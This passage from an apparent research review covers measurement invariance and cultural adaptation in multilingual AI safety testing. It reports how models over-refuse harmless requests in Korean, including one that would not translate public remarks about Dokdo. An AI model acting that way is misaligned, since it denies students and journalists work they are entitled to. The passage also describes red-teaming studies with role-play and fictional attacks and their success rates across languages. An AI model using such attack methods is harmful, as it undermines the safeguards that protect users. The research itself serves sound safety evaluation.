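The weakest form, configural invariance, requires only that the same questions measure the same trait in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal slopes, so that one more unit of the trait changes the answer by the same amount. Scalar invariance requires equal starting points as well.

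Surveys of self-rated health show why the distinction matters. Mohler and colleagues cite an analysis of five surveys from China, Germany, Sweden and the United States, in which inconsistent translation of the answer "fair" changed the distribution of answers. Suppose that true health runs from 0 to 10, and that the expected answer on a five-point scale is 1.5 + 0.3 × health in the original but 1.1 + 0.3 × health in the translation. People whose health is 5 will then average 3.0 on the original and 2.6 on the translation. Because the slopes are equal, researchers can still study whether people who exercise are healthier within each country, and compare the size of the effect between countries. But they can't say which country is healthier, because the translation alone lowers the expected answer by 0.4 points at every level of health.

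"The model is safer in Korean than in Thai" is a claim about averages, so it requires scalar invariance. This is hard to establish for AI models because there are few of them to compare. To check one question, a psychologist can match hundreds of pupils by their scores on the rest of the test, while a safety study may cover only a dozen models, several of them built by the same company. Invariance tests also examine only the questions on the test, so the results can look perfectly invariant even if the test omits a harm in every language.

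The *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), from the International Test Commission, put these checks in order, with 18 guidelines in six groups. The three preconditions are getting permission to use the test, checking that the trait it measures overlaps enough between the two populations, and limiting the influence of irrelevant cultural differences. A team therefore considers construct bias before translation begins, when it can still reject the test without losing much work. Five guidelines on development cover the choice of experts, the translation procedure, evidence that the wording and format suit the new population, and a pilot. Four on confirmation call for a large enough sample and statistical evidence of equivalence and reliability. The remaining six cover administration, interpretation and documentation, and include a warning not to compare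 scores beyond the level of invariance that the data support.

### Adopting, adapting or starting again

A team that wants to measure something in a new country can translate the existing test closely (adoption), change the questions that don't fit (adaptation), or build a new test. Adoption keeps the wording close enough for direct comparison, but it also keeps the original test's omissions. Adaptation can fix the hexagon question, perhaps by asking about another shape. If the trait differs between countries as much as filial piety does, only new questions will cover it.

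Adapting a test more makes it fit the place better but makes its scores harder to compare with those from other versions. Statistical methods can link partly different tests if they share enough questions, but the link weakens as local questions replace the shared ones. Mohler and colleagues describe an approach that combines translated questions with different ones for each country.

In a safety test, this might mean 100 translated requests that every country shares and another 100 that each country writes for itself. A model might give harmful answers to five of the shared requests in each of two countries, but to 10 of the local requests in the first country and 20 in the second. The shared requests are the better basis for comparison, and they show no difference. Each country can use its local results to identify its own risks, but these results don't show that the model is twice as dangerous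 in the second country, because that country's requests may be harder. Publishing only one combined score per country would hide these differences. Some safety benchmarks now run translated and adapted requests side by side, which at least keeps the two results separate.

### Global-MMLU

The best-documented case of this problem in AI testing is MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam of general knowledge with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from mathematics to law. Developers have often used translations of it to measure how well models work in other languages. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), 200 professional and volunteer annotators examined 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, and marked any that required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. At least three people reviewed each question, and the majority decided whether to mark it.

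They marked 792 questions, or 28%. Of the cultures they named, 86.5% were Western, and 84.9% of the regions were in North America or Europe. Nearly three quarters of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States. The exam includes US history and US law, and one section asks for moral judgments by "moral standards in the US", so even a flawless Korean translation of that section still tests American morals. The 28% only approximates the share for the whole exam, because the sample took the same number of questions from every subject, regardless of the subject's size.

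Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language, first on all 2,850 questions and then on the two parts separately. Compared with the full-set ranking, there were on average 5.7 changes of rank per language on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the rest. Part of this difference arises because the remaining questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them can hardly differ much from the overall one. The subjects also differ, since 56% of the culturally sensitive questions are from the humanities and 3% are from science and mathematics. A model that is good at philosophy and bad at algebra would therefore move up on the culturally sensitive part without knowing anything more about culture.

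In a smaller version of the exam, balanced with 200 questions of each kind, Singh and colleagues still found the rankings less stable on the culturally sensitive half. The effect is therefore probably real, though the 5.7 figure overstates it. It was weaker for the larger open models than for the mid-sized ones, and all 14 models date from 2024 or earlier.

The study also has evidence on fluency. Annotators who reviewed machine-translated questions changed 37% of them. In Yoruba, a major West African language, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored much higher on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones. Singh and colleagues suspect the models learned Yoruba largely from machine translations. If so, machine-translated tests will overstate models' abilities in the languages where there is the least other evidence of how they perform.

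Setting aside the culturally sensitive questions makes the exam fairer across languages, but it adds no questions about Korea. To get those, researchers have to collect local exams. Singh and colleagues point to INCLUDE, a benchmark that does this for 44 languages. The Korean and Turkish scores then come from different questions, so they are hard to compare for the same reason that the two countries' local safety requests are.

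### What translators and subject experts each do

Survey researchers divide the work of translation among people with different skills rather than rely on one native speaker for everything. Mohler and colleagues warn that speaking two languages doesn't make someone a translator, and that a trained translator normally can't be expected to know how survey questions work. Translators produce the wording, explain their choices and take part in the review. Survey specialists judge whether the new wording still measures the same thing. Experts on the survey's subject, such as health or household finance, answer questions the team has saved for them, often in a single sitting. Pretest respondents show whether ordinary people understand the result.

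When a project starts from a finished English questionnaire, translators do most of their work after someone else has decided what to ask. Mohler and colleagues concede that developing the questions matters more for comparison than translating them. They recommend trial translations early, while the original can still change. A translator who joins later can report that a question makes no sense in Amharic but has little chance to propose a better one.

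This division of labour doesn't fully carry over to AI safety. A health economist can advise on a questionnaire for 30 countries because much of the subject is the same in all of them. In safety testing, the subject is often specific to a place. An expert on fraud in general may know nothing about the payment apps that Korean fraudsters use, so the subject expert and the cultural expert have to be the same person or work closely together.

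Pretesting changes more when it is applied to safety tests. A survey team tries its questions on the kind of people who will answer them, and a puzzled respondent can say so. A safety test questions a model, which will usually answer even a request that no one in the target country would ever send. The test should therefore be pretested on residents, who can tell the team whether anyone would make such a request and what effect the answer could have there. They don't need to be translators or, for this part of the work, to know any English.

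## Do culturally adapted safety tests find failures that translated tests miss?

Behr and Hanke had to show the two German versions of a question to different people, because answering one version could affect a person's answer to the other. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by starting a new conversation for each request. They can give the same model both a translation and a local adaptation of an English request, then compare the answers. Several teams have done this, mostly in Korean and the languages of Southeast Asia. They disagree about whether adaptation makes models look more or less dangerous.

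### Adapted requests and small open models

In *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) compared translated and culturally adapted requests in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. For each language, they made 500 translations and 500 adaptations from the same English requests, covering 12 categories of harm. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both versions, while local experts collected material for the adaptations and reviewed the results. Four open models answered the requests: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Google's Gemma 3 and EXAONE 3.5 from the Korean company LG. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was harmful. All four models tested are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and now old.

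In one example, an English request to disparage Black New Yorkers becomes a request about people from a particular region of Korea, Japan or Thailand. The Khmer version targets Vietnamese people.

The attack success rates, averaged over the four models, were as follows:

| Language | Translated | Adapted | Average rise (points) | Smallest and largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | 9.1 | 2.8 and 14.8 |
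| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | 7.9 | 5.2 and 11.0 |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | 11.8 | 9.1 and 18.2 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | 8.5 | 2.6 and 18.6 |

The rate rose in all 16 pairings of language and model, by 9.3 points on average. The four models received the same requests, so the 16 results are not independent, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent rise.

The translated requests alone also revealed many failures. Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to 22.2% of them in Korean and 62.7% in Khmer, and adapting the Khmer requests raised the rate by only 6.9 percentage points. Anyone deciding whether to offer Qwen2.5 in Cambodia would have learned the most important fact, its high rate of harmful answers in Khmer, from the translated requests.

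Attack success rose in 44 of 48 combinations of language and harm category. The largest rises were in Khmer, for hate (24.4 points) and security threats (23.8). The four exceptions were Korean misinformation (down 15.5), Khmer illegal activities (down 9.2), Korean requests for organisations' sensitive information (down 3.0) and Japanese illegal activities (down 1.5). Choi and colleagues list these exceptions but do not explain them.

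Chance could account for most of the exceptions. In each combination, four models each answered only about 42 requests per version, so the margin of error is at least about 10 points. Three of the four falls and half of the 44 rises are smaller than that, so the overall count is better evidence than any single combination.

The fall for Korean misinformation is harder to dismiss. One possible reason for it is that adapted requests contain more detail, which can help a model recognise a threat. A request for a false story about a famous Korean event may be easier to refuse than a request for a vague one. Nobody has tested this explanation on these requests, but some evidence from English supports it.

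### Local knowledge, added detail or a change of language?

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *CAGE* and used it to build a Korean test. They collected English requests from six public tests and kept those that six models all put in the same category of harm. A model then rewrote each request to include every element its category requires, such as an act and a target, and replaced those elements with labelled blanks. Finally, a model filled the blanks with Korean material and turned the result into a natural Korean sentence. The material came from statutes and court decisions for crimes, and from news sites and online forums for hate and social conflict.

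This procedure let Kim, Lim and colleagues compare several sources of local knowledge. When they sent plain requests to Llama 3.1, literal translations succeeded 28.2% of the time. Requests that GPT-4.1 had adapted to Korea without outside sources succeeded 32.4% of the time, and fixed templates filled with hand-picked Korean names 31.9%. Requests that used the collected Korean material succeeded 43.8% of the time. The Korean sources evidently added something that GPT-4.1 couldn't supply on its own, although a newer model might supply more.

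Adaptation sometimes made requests less effective. On Gemma 2, GPT-4.1's adaptations (9.8%) and the templates (9.3%) both did worse than literal translation (14.6%).

The size of the effect also varies between the two papers. For Llama 3.1 in Korean, the gap between translated and adapted requests was 15.6 points in *CAGE* but 2.8 in the later comparison, which used the same method and judge. The later gap should, if anything, have been larger, because Choi and colleagues translated the original English requests, whereas *CAGE* translated rewritten versions that already contained the extra detail. The adapted requests used by Choi and colleagues therefore differed from the translations in detail as well as culture, although they claim that only the cultural content changed.

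Kim, Lim and colleagues found in a smaller Khmer trial that cultural adaptation raised attack success rates in every category on two sizes of Gemma 3. The rate for illegal activities rose from 19.2% to 22.8% on the smaller model, so the fall in that category in the four-language study probably does not reflect a consistent pattern in Khmer.

To separate detail from culture, Kim, Lim and colleagues made four sets of 600 requests. Two were in English with an American or general Western setting, and two were in Korean with a Korean setting. Within each language, one set was more detailed than the other. Plain requests from these sets had the following success rates:

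| Model | English, less detail | English, more detail | Korean, less detail | Korean, more detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 16.7% | 8.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 3.5% | 6.9% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 13.6% | 21.9% | 18.1% | 23.1% |

For Llama, more detail halved the success rate in English but raised it in Korean. Kim, Lim and colleagues conclude that the model used the English details to recognise a threat but did not understand what the Korean details implied. This explanation is plausible for Llama, but more detail raised the success rate in both languages for the other two models.

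The paper also reports a "culture effect" of 35 points for Llama, the difference between its results on the two detailed sets. This figure can't measure culture alone, because the language changes along with the setting. Llama may refuse less often in Korean, whatever the request is about. For EXAONE, which specialises in Korean, the difference was only 1.2 points. The paper credits EXAONE with carrying its safety training over to both settings, but the small difference shows only that the model behaves consistently. It still gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of the requests in each language.

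*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026), a Korean test that pairs text with images, reports that attack success rose from 29.4% to 38.2% as requests went from English to Korean translations and then to culturally adapted Korean. That rise reflects changes in both language and cultural content. A closer comparison, using about a sixth of the requests, kept the language Korean and changed only the cultural content. In that comparison, attack success on one model, Qwen3-VL 8B, rose from 37.4% to 40.1%. A difference of 2.7 points on one model is weak evidence that cultural adaptation raises attack success.

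### Varying language and setting separately

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) designed *ROK-FORTRESS* to separate the effects of language and cultural setting. It contains 1,235 harmful requests about national security and public safety, including weapons, political violence, organised crime and leaks of military information. The 565 requests that mention nothing specific to a country exist in two versions, English and Korean. The other 670 mention particular institutions, people or places and exist in four versions, with an American and a Korean setting in each language. To change the setting, native Korean speakers replaced each American reference with a comparable Korean one, such as one military test site for another. They were not allowed to use AI tools.

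The test scores each answer from 0 to 100 by how harmful it is. Each request comes with up to seven yes-or-no questions about what the answer reveals, weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. For example, if a request has three questions with weights 1, 2 and 3, and an answer gets a yes only on the question with weight 3, it scores 3 out of 6, or 50. A safe refusal scores 0. A model's harm score is its average over all requests.

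Lee and colleagues then define two drops. The first uses the 565 requests that mention no country, and the second uses the other 670:

language drop = score in English − score in Korean

setting drop = ½ × [(English with US setting − English with Korean setting) + (Korean with US setting − Korean with Korean setting)]

Suppose a model has these (invented) harm scores on the 670 requests:

| | US setting | Korean setting |
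|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 34 |
| Korean | 28 | 26 |

Moving from an American to a Korean setting lowers the score by 6 in English and by 2 in Korean, so the average setting drop is 4. At one point the paper's discussion describes this drop as the English comparison alone, but the formula averages both languages. In this example, the effect of language also depends on the setting. Switching from English to Korean lowers the score by 12 in an American setting but by only 8 in a Korean one, so a test that translated the requests and kept the American setting would overstate how much difference the language makes when people ask about Korea.

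The real results went in the opposite direction from those for the small open models. Across 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and four Korean ones, changing the wording from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, while changing the setting to a Korean one lowered it by about 4. The Korean setting lowered the score of every model when the wording was English, and of 11 of the 14 when it was Korean. The two changes interacted clearly in only two models, both Korean, where the drop from Korean wording was about 7 points smaller in a Korean setting.

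Lee and colleagues had expected Korean settings to get past Western-centred safety training, so they checked whether the result was an artefact. Human raters scoring a sample of 97 tasks found a difference in the same direction for all five models examined, though it was statistically significant for only two. A simpler score that ignored severity also showed the drop in harm when the language was Korean. Models refused more often in Korean, but this didn't fully explain the drop, since 12 of the 14 models also gave less harmful answers in Korean when they did answer.

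Some of the extra refusals were mistakes. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same subject, and models refused up to about twice as many of the harmless requests in Korean as in English. Part of the apparent safety in Korean therefore comes from a greater tendency to refuse, which also denies answers to people with legitimate questions.

### Elaborate attacks and plain requests

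Most of the requests in *ROK-FORTRESS* are elaborate attacks that hide their purpose, for instance behind role play or a fictional story. The team had refined the attacks by trying them repeatedly on Gemini, GPT, Claude and Llama, all developed by American companies. Attacks tuned this way may depend on exact wording and familiar references, so translating them or changing their setting could make them less effective. The harm score would then fall even if the model were no better at recognizing the danger.

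To test this, Lee and colleagues cut every request to one or two sentences that asked directly for the harmful content. The models complied with only 9.6% of these, and the average language drop shrank from about 10 points to 0.9. This average combined opposite results for different kinds of model. The five closed models, which their developers offer only as a service, complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while the five open models from outside Korea complied 6.0 points more often in Korean. Of the Korean models, HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2 complied less often in Korean, by 15.0 and 7.1 points, and the other two showed almost no difference.

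The open models, then, were safer in Korean only against elaborate attacks, which suggests that translation had made those attacks less effective. The closed models were more cautious in Korean whether or not the attacks were elaborate, so their developers' safety training probably contributed. Size can't fully explain the difference between open and closed models, because the open ones include some very large models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.

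This only partly reconciles *ROK-FORTRESS* with the earlier studies. The split concerns the language of a request, so it explains why a translated request can be more dangerous than the English original, but not why adapting the setting of a request already in Korean raised attack success in one study and lowered harm in another.

### Contested content in Southeast Asia

A guard model has to recognise a harmful request rather than refuse it, so its failures can show more directly whether it lacks knowledge. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 guard models, general-purpose models and moderation services in English, Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese.

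The test has three parts. For the first part, which is general, speakers of each language corrected machine translations of items from existing English tests. For the second, native speakers chose topics from their own countries, such as festivals, landmarks and public figures, and wrote safe and harmful requests about them in both English and the local language. For the third, templates turned lists of things people should not do in each country into requests for content that would encourage or explain the act, or present it as proper behaviour. GPT-4o wrote the answers to these requests, and translators translated both into the local languages.

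GPT-4o, which had the highest average score for classifying requests, did as follows (100 is perfect):

| Requests | English | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| General, translated from English tests | 94.9 | 92.3 |
| Local topics, written by native speakers | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| Content about things not to do | 65.2 | 59.7 |

Across all the models, scores in each part were 5 to 6 points lower in the local languages than in English. They were about 36 points lower on the things not to do than on the general requests, even when both were in English. A model that reads English well can still fail to recognize why a request would be offensive in Myanmar.

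Models did very well on the requests about local topics, so local names and places were not the obstacle. The wording of those requests made them clearly safe or clearly harmful, but in the third part a model often has to know about the taboo to see any problem. The requests in the third part are most like the gardening poster, which looks harmless in any language to someone who doesn't know the history.

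The 36-point loss nevertheless exaggerates the gap in knowledge, partly because of how the test is scored. The score combines precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the model flags. Precision depends on the share of items that are harmful. Suppose a guard model catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. When half of all requests are harmful, 90% of its flags are correct, but when only a fifth are harmful, 69% are correct, even though the model's error rates haven't changed.

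The first two parts contain about equal numbers of safe and harmful requests. The third has many items that Tasawong and colleagues labelled "sensitive" because their annotators reached no clear majority. They counted sensitive requests as safe, which lowers the share of harmful requests and makes a high score harder to get. But they counted sensitive answers as harmful, and the loss on answers was only about 21 points.

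The third part was also harder because they kept only requests that the model had not refused when it generated the answers, which excluded the most obviously harmful ones. A substantial difference probably remains after allowing for all this, but its size is uncertain.

Tasawong and colleagues told three guard models to consider local norms, and only one improved. SEA-LION, which was pre-trained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text, gained 7.3 points on local-language requests in the third part of the test, while GPT-4o lost 1.5 and Llama 3.3 lost 2.7. Telling a model to use cultural knowledge doesn't give it that knowledge. However, AI Singapore, the research programme behind the test, also developed SEA-LION, so the result would be more convincing if another team repeated it.

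### Why the studies disagree

The studies tested different models. Choi and colleagues and Kim, Lim and colleagues ran their main comparisons on small open models, whose developers may have done little safety training outside English. Most of the models in *ROK-FORTRESS* are much stronger, and the most cautious of them may treat a Korean military base as a warning sign in itself. But the Korean setting also lowered the weaker models' harm scores in that study, so the choice of models explains only part of the disagreement.

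The adaptations also differed in kind. *CAGE* added material from Korean law, news and forums, while *ROK-FORTRESS* replaced American references with Korean ones and kept the harmful purpose the same. Lee and colleagues cite this kind of difference to explain why their results do not match those of *KSAFE-MM*. Replacing references gives a fair comparison but adds no new harms. It also leaves most requests unchanged, because few contain cultural elements. Kim, An and colleagues found them in only 8–10% of the items in an English test.

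Even *CAGE* fills in the blanks of an English request, so like Neuwinger and colleagues' system it can't produce a threat that has no English counterpart. To cover such threats, researchers have to start with the country, as *XL-SafetyBench* does. Kim, An and colleagues did the same for the second part of their test, which draws on Korean social issues and online discussions. Attack success in that part averaged 30.9%, compared with 37.9% in the part that came from English. They warn against attributing the gap to culture, because the two parts also differ in their topics, images and wording. The same caution applies to tests where the local part scores higher.

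Who wrote the requests may also matter. Language models wrote them for *CAGE*, for the four-language study and for most of *KSAFE-MM*, while people wrote those in *ROK-FORTRESS*. A model that adapts a request may make it blunter or clumsier, or add details that change how dangerous it is. Experts reviewed the adapted requests in the four-language study for naturalness and intent, but a request can pass that review and still be easier to answer than the translated version.

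Automated judges add further uncertainty. Kim, An and colleagues used two judges and counted an answer as harmful if either objected. If they had required both to agree, average attack success on the local part would have been 13.8% instead of 30.9%. The most and least vulnerable models were the same under both rules, but the 17-point difference is larger than nearly all the effects of adaptation in these studies. Using the same judge for translated and adapted requests cancels out a general tendency to be strict or lenient, but not mistakes that occur mainly with local content.

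Such mistakes are likely. Lee and colleagues compared many panels of three judges with human raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The panel that did best on the original English requests scored 0.88 on those but only 0.75 on the fully Korean versions, so they chose a different panel that did reasonably well on all four versions. Choi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge in four languages and report no human check of its verdicts.

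Some of this research also comes from companies with a commercial interest in the answer. Employees of Datumo, a Korean company that sells data for training and testing AI, wrote *CAGE* and the four-language study. Scale AI, which produced *ROK-FORTRESS* with the Korea AI Safety Institute, sells the same kind of data. Both companies benefit if developers believe that translation is not enough, and both have published papers saying so, although one company found that adaptation raised risk and the other found that it lowered risk. Their shared interest therefore can't explain why their results differ, but it is a reason to give more weight to their numbers than to their recommendations.

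Differences in the attacks and the added material seem the most likely causes. A decisive experiment would give the strongest current models plain requests, written by residents, about new local harms and compare the models' answers with their answers to matched translated requests. None of these studies did that.

### Failures that an average can hide

A culturally adapted test is useful if it shows how a model responds to requests that people in the country would really make, whether that raises or lowers the attack success rate. A higher rate alone doesn't make a test better, because researchers can raise it with stronger attacks that reveal nothing about Korea.

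Average failure rates also don't show whether adaptation finds failures that translation misses. If a model gives harmful answers to 30 of 100 translated requests and to 39 of the matching adapted requests, the adapted test might have repeated all 30 failures and added nine, or it might have missed all 30 and found 39 in other pairs. The rate rises by nine percentage points either way, but in the second case a developer who ran only one of the tests would miss at least 30 failures. Choi and colleagues matched every translation with an adaptation, so they could have reported the results for each pair, but they published only the rates.

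In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee and colleagues examined 1,824 cases in which the same model responded safely to a request in one setting, Korean or American, and unsafely in the other. According to an automated analysis, Korean names or institutions influenced the outcome in 1,614 of them. Some responses became unsafe in the Korean setting and others became safe, so a Korean setting can expose failures that the American version would miss, even when the average harm score falls.

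The average may fall for several reasons. The translated test may have exaggerated the danger because it used American targets, which the model knows more about. The attack may be less effective in the new setting, in which case a Korean attacker could make it work again by writing a new version. Or the model may refuse more requests about Korean subjects in general. A developer can check the second explanation by making the same requests without the attack, and the third by making harmless requests about Korean subjects.

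Tests for over-refusal also need harmless requests that are local. HyperCLOVA X THINK had the lowest attack success rate on the local part of *KSAFE-MM*, at 10.4%, but it refused 51.0% of the requests. Kim, An and colleagues also describe a model that would not translate public remarks about Dokdo, islands that both Korea and Japan claim, because a translation might spread the controversy. A Korean student or journalist could need that translation, but an over-refusal test written in the United States would probably not include such a request.

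## Which harms need cultural knowledge, and for which does fluency suffice?

The average score on a safety test combines results for harms that are much the same everywhere with results for harms that vary by country. A team that can afford only a few local experts can decide which harms to assign to them by asking, for each kind of harm, whether its definition holds across countries, whether it takes a local form, and whether its severity depends on local conditions.

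A definition from an English harm taxonomy works in another country if people there would consider roughly the same things harmful. This holds for murder for hire but not for unacceptable political speech, since insulting the king is a serious crime in Thailand and legal in Britain.

A harm takes a local form if someone who knows its definition could still fail to recognise it. The gardening poster is incitement to violence, which any taxonomy covers, but nobody could work that out from the definition alone. Kim and colleagues used a similar check for *KSAFE-MM*. They had a model adapt their requests and told it to leave a request unchanged if it had no substantive Korean version.

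How much harm an answer does can depend on local conditions. For example, revealing that a man is gay may embarrass him in one country and lead to his imprisonment in another.

The answers also show what the local experts should do. If the definition doesn't apply locally, they have to redraft it before anyone writes requests. If only the form of the harm is local, the team can keep the definition and ask residents to write new requests. If only the severity varies, translated requests are enough, but someone with local knowledge should help grade the model's responses and set the threshold for refusal. A harm that raises none of these problems needs only a good translation.

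| Harm | Does the definition travel? | Does its local form matter? | Does severity depend on local conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and malware instructions | Yes | Rarely | Yes for weapons, less for malware |
| Self-harm | Mostly | Sometimes (euphemisms, methods) | Yes (access to means and to help) |
| Sexual exploitation | Yes at the core, less for age limits | Often (slang, ways of recruiting) | Somewhat |
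| Privacy | Partly | Often (identity numbers, registers) | Yes |
| Fraud | Yes | Nearly always | Somewhat |
| Hate speech | Partly | Nearly always | Yes |
| Religious and social taboos | No | Nearly always | Yes |
| Political speech | No | Nearly always | Yes |

These answers are judgments about typical requests, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. For hate speech, *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test of image generators, had a language model play judges from six regions and score requests for harm out of 10. Each region's judge gave that region's own hate codes higher scores than the other five judges did. The gap was smallest for Europe (0.55 points), whose far-right codes are well documented, and largest for North America (1.25), whose items used obscure numbers and symbols. Simulated judges are a poor substitute for residents, but the result suggests that how hard a code is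 for outsiders to judge depends on how well documented it is, not only on how far away it comes from.

Even defining a taboo takes cultural knowledge, so *Pluralis v0.1* scores each answer twice, once for globally recognised harm and once for cultural appropriateness. The worst cultural score goes to answers that do things such as break strict local laws or worsen communal conflict, so raters need to know those laws and conflicts to assign it.

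Self-harm depends less on cultural knowledge, because most of its definition applies across cultures. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports that none of the datasets it audited had any self-harm examples in Hausa, not even translated ones. Competent translators could fill much of that gap without waiting for a Hausa taxonomy.

### What native speakers called local

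For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 7,400 harmful requests and label each one as a global or a local harm. The global harms included a question about hiring a hitman, and the local ones included a Hindi request for ways to threaten Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system, into leaving school.

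The writers labelled 34% of the requests local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. English had 42%, more than Hindi or Russian, so English requests are not a culturally neutral baseline. The differences between languages may be due more to the writers than to the places, though, because writers had a lot of freedom in choosing their requests and, according to the instructions, many submissions had the wrong label.

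The "local" label also covers several different problems. The instructions told writers to apply it to a question about the best way to consume marijuana because many countries allow the drug, so the definition of harm varies by country. They also applied it to a mother's question about her "little monkey", an endearment in some languages that is very offensive in Persian, where the problem is the wording. The request about Dalits would count as a threat anywhere, and only its target is local. The 34% therefore doesn't mean that an English taxonomy would miss a third of harms.

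### What training on one kind of harm does for the other

Aakanksha and colleagues then trained a small model, Aya 23, on global examples, local examples or both, mixed with ordinary training data. A larger model had generated most of the safety examples by rephrasing the native speakers' requests. In their best-balanced method, they first trained the model to imitate the better of two answers and then to prefer it over the worse one. The shares of harmful answers were as follows (the first row follows from the reductions they report):

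| Safety examples in training | Global requests | Local requests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 36% | about 26% |
| Global only | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Local only | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Both | 12.9% | 10.6% |

Training on examples of global harms more than halved harmful answers to local requests, so a model can learn to refuse more of these requests without seeing an example of every local harm. Training on local examples reduced harmful answers to both global and local requests even further, which surprised the researchers. That advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the model was trained by imitation alone, a simpler method.

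The transfer looks less dependable when broken down by language. Global examples alone reduced harmful answers to local requests by 71% in Hindi but by only 6% in French. Adding local examples raised the French reduction to 45% and improved the result in the other five languages.

GPT-4 judged the answers, and native speakers checked a sample. On the model trained with both kinds, GPT-4 rated 14.4% of the sampled answers harmful, and the native speakers rated 30.5% harmful. Aakanksha and colleagues present the comparison as support for using GPT-4 as the judge, because it agreed with the native speakers on about 80% of individual answers. But the native speakers found about twice as much harm, so the low figures in the table are probably far too low. Their ratings still confirm that training helped, since they rated 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful. The study did not test for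 over-refusal, so some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

### A shared tendency to refuse

Such transfer makes sense if a model has one general tendency to refuse, rather than a separate skill for each harm. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, looked for this tendency in 16 models from five companies. They ran most models at several randomness settings, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration received 315 harmful requests ten times in each of ten languages, which produced 1.9 million answers.

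Configurations that refused one kind of harm usually refused the others. In a factor analysis, which looks for common patterns behind many scores, the main pattern was 7.4 times as strong as the next. With requests from another test, XSafety, the ratio was 3.3, just above the cut-off of 3 for treating safety as a single trait.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different kinds of harmful request mainly through a shared mechanism. Comparing models can't establish this by itself, because a company that trains carefully against weapons requests probably trains carefully against fraud too, so its models would tend to refuse both even if they handled the two separately. The studies they cite of models' internal workings are better evidence. A shared mechanism would still help only after the model had recognised the harm, and GPT-4o had difficulty doing that with the taboos in *SEA-SafeguardBench*.

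English was the most vulnerable language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two versions of Claude, so the count comes from only a handful of models. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali ones. An audit of its answers in English and three other languages attributed only 2.2% of them to incomprehension, and correcting for those changed the rates by less than a percentage point. Failure to understand Bengali therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap.

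### Bad translations and poor cultural fit

Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate the reasons why a request fails in one language and not in another. They used item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. In simplified form, their model is:

chance of a safe answer = S(model's safety − request's difficulty in English − language's difficulty − leftover gap)

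The curve S turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%. The full version also allows a model's safety to vary by language and some requests to separate safe from unsafe models more sharply than others.

If a model's safety is 2 and a request's difficulty in English is 0, the model will answer safely 88% of the time in English. If Swahili makes every request harder by 0.3, the expected rate falls to 85%. If the model actually answers safely only 55% of the time in Swahili, this request has a leftover gap of 1.5. The give-away word in the hexagon question would produce such a gap.

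The largest gaps came from a request about how to hot-wire a car, which in the Bengali version asked how to warm one. In the Chinese version, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. Zhang and colleagues identified six such severe mistranslations among the 50 largest gaps. Softened wording can make a model look unsafe for answering a nearly harmless question. A fluent reader could have caught these errors, although the original test's developers had described its translations as native.

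Bad translation mattered mainly for such outliers. Overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in gaps. Three native speakers, of Chinese, Thai and Bengali, then examined 30 requests that had large gaps despite perfect translations. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, and the other 18 remain unexplained. One of the 12 was a request for someone's Social Security number, an American identifier with no direct equivalent in some countries.

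Among the 100 largest gaps, theft had the highest average, and weapons and fraud ranked above hate speech. The study used only translated English requests, so it could not find gaps caused by local slurs that no English author had thought of. This may be why its ranking seems to contradict the table of harms, in which hate speech needs more local knowledge than weapons. Theft ranked first partly because of the hot-wiring request, which accounted for at least seven of its 18 entries. Harm category and language together explained only 8% of the variation in gaps, so it is worth checking individual requests as well as categories.

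### Tricks and plain harms in Indian languages

*Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of request in a test called CompositeHarm. Half of its 280 English requests relied on tricks such as role play, and half described real-world harms such as fraud and hate speech. Student reviewers corrected machine translations of the requests into five Indian languages. The average attack success rate across three open models rose from 4.7% in English to 6.1% in Hindi, about 10% in Assamese and Marathi, 21.1% in Kannada and 22.0% in Gujarati.

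Shukla and colleagues report that translation raised attack success more for the tricks than for the real-world harms. They suggest that a model's concept of fraud or violence transfers between languages more easily than its ability to detect a trick. If so, fluent translators could test for real-world harms reasonably well. The evidence is weak, though, because they don't publish separate success rates for the tricks and the harms.

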